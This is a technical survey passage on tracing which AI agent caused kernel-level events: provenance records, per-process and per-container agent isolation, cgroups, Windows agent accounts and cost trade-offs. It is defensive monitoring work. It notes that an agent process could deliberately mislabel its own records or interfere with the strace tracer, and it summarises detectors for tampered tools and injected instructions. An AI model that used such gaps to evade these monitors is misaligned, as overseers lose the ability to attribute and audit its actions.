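Several safeguards protect the record but don't solve this problem. CamFlow accepts application provenance only from programs with the Linux permission `CAP_AUDIT_WRITE`, and attaches each log message to the process that wrote it. This shows which process wrote a label, but not whether the label is correct. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, the paper on LPM, describes how to securely combine provenance from different layers and authenticate communication between machines.

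Pasquier and colleagues also suggest using a security chip to verify the software on a machine. As the kernel and other important software load, the machine computes a hash of each file, which is a short value derived from the file's contents. Another machine can compare these hashes with known good values. A match is evidence that the machine loaded the expected software, but that software may still label an event incorrectly.

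### Accidental and deliberate mislabelling

Most wrong labels probably come from ordinary bugs. Before version 2.1.214, Claude Code had such a bug in Agent SDK and non-interactive sessions. Log records created outside the current span's asynchronous context, such as in the code that handles a permission prompt, got the calling application's trace IDs instead of the current span's. The bug would not have changed the kernel record.

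A second source can catch such errors if it identifies the agent differently. For example, the asyncio task numbers that OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool observes could show that the read of `customers.csv` and the start of process 4177 came from the same task. If the application labelled the read A and the process start B, one of the labels would be wrong. The text of the model requests could provide a similar check.

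Agreement among the application's own records is weaker evidence, because the span, the `TRACEPARENT` value and the published thread context may all come from one variable that holds the current operation. If the framework fails to update that variable, all three will identify the same wrong agent. Developers can look for this bug by running two agents at the same time, giving each a file that the other never uses, and checking that each read is labeled with the right agent.

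Deliberate mislabelling is harder to rule out, and researchers have found that an application can falsify the unit boundaries it supplies. Records from the suspect process can't rule it out even if they all agree, because the same program produced them. The useful evidence comes from systems that the process doesn't control, such as the kernel, the model provider and the tool server. Copying the log to another machine that doesn't allow edits also helps, because the process can't change entries it has already sent.

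Even these sources have limits. Process 4100 assembled both conversations, so a provider can confirm only what it received and sent back. If its records showed that a conversation containing the customer data received a reply asking for the upload, that would still be good evidence against a log that blamed the other conversation.

Signing the log entries wouldn't identify the agent either. A signature can show that process 4100 produced an entry. Separate keys for A and B would add little, because the whole process shares the memory that would hold both keys.

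## Would one process or container per agent remove the problem?

The alternative to annotation is to run each agent in its own process or container, so that the kernel's units coincide with the agents. Suppose agent A stays in process 4100 and agent B runs in process 4150. The kernel would then record:

```
customers.csv  --read,    t1-->  process 4100
notes.md       --read,    t2-->  process 4150
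process 4150   --write,   t3-->  summary.txt
process 4100   --start,   t4-->  process 4177
process 4177   --connect, t5-->  remote address
```

Both false dependencies disappear without any annotation, and swapping the two reads would change the log. A framework bug also can't put A's file read under B's PID, because the kernel fills in the PID itself. The investigator still needs to know which agent each process ran, but that is one fact per process instead of one per event.

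### An agent whose identifier is its PID

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a runtime in which each agent is an ordinary Unix process, identified by its PID. The process keeps the conversation and sends it to a remote model, which stores nothing between calls. The model can request four tools: `sh` runs a shell command, `fork` starts a child agent, `exec` replaces the running program, and `exit` ends the agent.

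Delegation therefore starts a new process, and the kernel can log that start. The parent passes the task to the child as a command-line argument, so the log can also contain the child's instructions. To find the agent behind a file operation, an investigator can go up the process tree, past any shells and tools, to the nearest ancestor running Quine. However, the process start doesn't show whether the child received its parent's conversation. Ke says in one place that a child inherits the parent's context history and in another that it begins with an independent context.

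In one demonstration, an agent had eight turns to search 1,000 files for unusual content, too few to read them one by one. It started ten workers, and some of those started 25 more in total. This made 36 sessions on three levels, and each session had its own process.

When its conversation nears the model's length limit, a Quine agent can save its progress in environment variables or files and then call `exec` to load a fresh copy of Quine with the same task. The PID, parent and open files stay the same, but the conversation is gone. In a second demonstration, one agent did this nine times while working through about 178,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads), so a single PID covered ten successive conversations.

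That is probably still one agent instance, because the saved progress serves the same purpose as a summary of an old conversation. But `exec` can also load Quine with a different task, which is better treated as a new instance under the old PID, or load a program that isn't an agent at all. If the audit rules cover `exec`, an investigator can see each change and compare the command lines. But they shouldn't treat the process before and after a change as two unconnected units. Progress saved in environment variables can carry information from a file the agent read before the change into one it wrote afterwards, and standard audit records don't include those variables.

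Ke presents these runs as feasibility demonstrations rather than benchmarks, and neither run tests attribution. The design also covers only a single machine, and Ke leaves composition across machines to future work.

### One container and one tracer per session

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, put the boundary around a larger unit. The researchers, from Amazon Web Services and the University of Georgia, ran each session in a new container with its own copy of `strace`, the system-call tracer. A session is one run of one prompt, from the start of the container to its removal. Two features of the design keep sessions apart:

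- Each container has its own PID namespace, a separate set of process numbers, and no process outside the container can descend from its first process. `strace` begins at that first process and follows every child.
- Each copy of `strace` writes to its own log inside its own container, so events from different sessions never mix.

An event can therefore enter a session's log only if a process descended from that session's first process caused it. The recorder doesn't have to match times, commands or text.

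To test this, the researchers ran three sessions at a time in each of ten trials, 30 in all. Each session ran a script that put that session's tag into file names, commands and written text. The logs contained 8,240 events, and no log contained another session's tag. Only 720 log lines carried a tag, so this check alone covered a small part of the record. A separate monitor compared the processes with their containers and found no mismatch. The scripts weren't real agents, but that matters little because the guarantee depends on process descent, not on what the program does.

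The guarantee depends on a working tracer. The containers have permission to trace processes, which a hostile agent could use to interfere with `strace`. Such attempts would appear in the log, but King and colleagues didn't test whether their detectors would flag them.

Everything inside the container belongs to the same session. If agents A and B both ran in process 4100 inside one container, the log would contain the same ambiguous events as before. King and colleagues' study covers neither multi-agent work nor the attribution of events to individual tool calls.

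They also exclude three kinds of deployment:

- agents that run directly on a shared machine, without a wrapper that sets a boundary around their processes;
- long-running agent services that were already running when the tracer started;
- agents built into code editors or desktop applications.

Code editors are a large exception. Ke describes the agents in Cursor and GitHub Copilot as parts of their host application, with no process lifecycles of their own. For such cases, King and colleagues suggest attaching the tracer late, adding plug-ins to editors, or using eBPF to tag each process with its container when it starts. They leave all three to future work.

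A product that uses containers may not fit the design either. According to Ke, systems such as OpenHands and SWE-agent put an agent's tools in a container but run the control loop in a separate controller process. When there are several agents, they usually run as threads or coroutines within that controller. Separate containers could distinguish the agents' shell commands, but the controller's file reads and model calls would still share a PID.

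### Why detection is not attribution

King and colleagues separated the sessions to study attack detection. Their ACE collection has 4,047 sessions, each with a system-call trace, a list of the available tools and a transcript. They tested ten detectors on application evidence, kernel evidence and both together.

The table shows results for three detectors on attack families absent from their training data. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen session labelled harmless. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

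| Detector | Application evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, which combines decision trees | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained further for this task | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Seven of the ten detectors scored highest with combined evidence on unfamiliar attacks, and all ten did when training had included the same kinds of attack. But the highest score on unfamiliar attacks, 0.922, came from a detector using kernel evidence alone.

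The two kinds of evidence also reveal different attacks. When a tampered tool copied credentials into a log file, the average score across detectors was 0.976 with kernel evidence and 0.586 with application evidence, because the theft never appeared in the transcript. For malicious instructions in retrieved documents, the average was 0.703 with kernel evidence and 0.906 with application evidence. Those attacks changed the text without causing distinctive system calls.

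These scores apply to whole sessions, not to the agents within them. XGBoost and TabPFN use totals and rates, such as how many files a session opened and how many addresses it contacted. If A and B shared a container and swapped the files they read, the kernel totals would stay the same, so a detector that used only those totals would give both runs the same score. It might correctly flag the session as an attack without any evidence of which agent was responsible.

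Combining the application and kernel evidence doesn't link tool calls to the system calls they caused either. For these detectors, the researchers put the application totals and the kernel totals side by side without making that link. They first had to attribute events to sessions, because a detector can't learn much from a trace that may contain another session's events.

### A control group for each tool call

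Boundaries can also enclose less than a whole agent. Steinder and Franke say the right unit for observing agents is still undefined, because a single model call is too small and a full run takes a lot of resources to record. A tool call is larger than a model call and smaller than a full run.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, use Linux control groups (cgroups), which let the kernel limit the resources of a group of processes, to separate tool calls. Their system works as follows:

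1. A wrapper around the Bash shell intercepts each command that the agent runs through `bash -c`.
2. The wrapper creates a cgroup, named after a PID and the time, and moves the command's process into it.
3. When the command ends, the wrapper records its duration and peak memory use and removes the cgroup.

The agent framework needs no changes. The wrapper's cgroups are meant to control memory, but they could also help with lineage. Child processes normally start in their parent's cgroup, so one cgroup name would cover everything a command started. Linux Audit has a field that can hold this name, but the recorder would have to copy it before the wrapper removes the cgroup.

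The name contains neither a tool-call ID nor an agent ID. If A and B shared process 4100, the wrapper would separate their shell commands but not show which agent requested each one. A framework could fix this by passing both IDs to the wrapper.

The wrapper also misses work that doesn't go through the shell. In 144 runs of coding tasks with Claude Code, Bash commands accounted for 98.8% of tool time with GLM-4.7-Flash and 80.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Those shares may overstate how much of the record the wrapper would cover, because file reads and edits typically took less than half a second each.

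Zheng and colleagues have tested the resource limits only in a preliminary way, by replaying three recorded patterns of memory use at 50 times their original speed. When memory was tight, all three workloads finished with the system, but one ran out of memory without it. They didn't test attribution.

### Separate accounts on Windows

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced a separate standard account for agents that act on a user's behalf. In the preview, each agent has its own account and permissions, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on.

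Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two of the several kinds of boundary in a newer system, Microsoft Execution Containers. Session isolation runs the agent under a distinct user account, and Windows attributes all activity from the container to that account. Process isolation restricts which files and network addresses a program can use, but keeps it within the user's own environment.

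*Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that the containers had become generally available. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, said that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. In the coding example from Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent runs in the user's session and Windows can tag the agent's processes for attribution. Agents can therefore run under a separate account, but not all of them do.

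If an agent has its own account rather than sharing the person's, the log can show whether the agent or the person deleted a file. But if several agents share an account, it doesn't identify which one acted, just as a PID doesn't when several agents run in one process. A developer can put a single tool or an entire agent in a container, and the container's identity covers everything inside, including any sub-agents.

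Microsoft doesn't specify in its descriptions whether two simultaneous conversations with the same agent get different accounts, so an account may identify the agent product rather than the agent instance. Microsoft also lists a tamper-evident audit log among its principles for agents, but as something Windows should support rather than as a feature of the preview.

### What separation costs

The best measurements come from the 144 runs in the AgentCgroup study, each in its own container on a machine with 128 GB of memory:

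| Cost | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Memory for the agent program itself | about 185 MB per agent, or 12 GB for 64 agents |
| Peak memory during tool calls | up to 2–4 GB |
| Size of the container image | 3.5 GB on average |
| Start-up of the container and agent | 31–48% of total task time |

Much of the 12 GB comes from running the agents in separate processes, because agents in one process can share a single copy of the program. The peaks would occur either way, since a test suite or compiler needs that memory wherever the agent runs. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the peaks would limit the machine to 32–64 agents. The 12 GB is less than a tenth of the machine's memory, so running coding agents in separate processes may not greatly reduce how many fit on it. The 185 MB would matter much more for agents that mostly wait for model replies and run few programs.

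Start-up time is a stronger argument against giving every sub-agent its own container. Tasks with Claude Haiku took 5.8 minutes on average, and even at 31% of that, start-up would take about 108 seconds. A sub-agent call took only about 18 seconds, so a new container of this kind could take six times as long to start as the sub-agent takes to do its work. Most of the start-up time went on adjusting file ownership in the large container images. Running separate processes inside an existing container would avoid that step, and using smaller images or starting containers in advance would reduce the delay.

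Communication overhead is harder to judge because none of these studies measured it. Agents in separate processes can't share an in-memory queue, so they have to copy each message through a pipe, socket or file. For ordinary text, this probably adds very little time compared with the wait for a model to respond. Rewriting frameworks that rely on shared memory may be the larger burden. Ke acknowledges that Quine gives up some of the flexibility of such frameworks.

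### What separation leaves open

Running one agent per process would replace some of the seven annotations that the application would otherwise have to record:

| Annotation | What one process per agent provides |
|---|---|
| Agent instance identifier | The machine, PID and start time are enough until the agent moves or `exec` loads a different task or program. |
| Creation | The process start usually leads to the creator, but doesn't show whether the new agent received a copied history. |
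| Ownership of work | The PID and process tree supply it for local work. |
| Messages and shared memory | Messages have to use channels that the kernel can record. The log shows contact but not the text. |
| Tool call | Still needed, because one agent can start the same program for different reasons. |
| Remote identifier | Still needed, because the provider's processes are outside the local record. |
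| Resumption | Still needed, because the agent continues in another process. |

All of this depends on every agent having its own process, with no sub-agents created in memory. The kernel can't confirm that, so the investigator has to rely on the framework's design or inspect the program. Either is still easier than checking an agent label on every event.

Shared tool servers undo part of the benefit, because a server that works for both agents still acts under a single PID. Giving each agent a private copy of the server would restore the separation but use more memory. Private copies wouldn't be enough if they all sent their requests to one database server, because that server's process would do the reading and writing for every agent.

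For remote calls, giving each agent its own process or container improves only the local part of the provenance record. The kernel can show that agent A's process contacted the provider and agent B's did not, which rules out B as the source of that connection. But if A and B reuse the same hosted container, the local log can't show what happens there.

A resumed agent gets a new PID, but its account can stay the same. If the agent always runs under an account that no other agent uses, the account name can connect its work before and after a restart. On Windows, an Entra identity could perhaps do this across machines. The application would still have to record which saved state the agent resumed from. To keep one process per agent, a Temporal worker would also have to start a new process for each agent it resumes.
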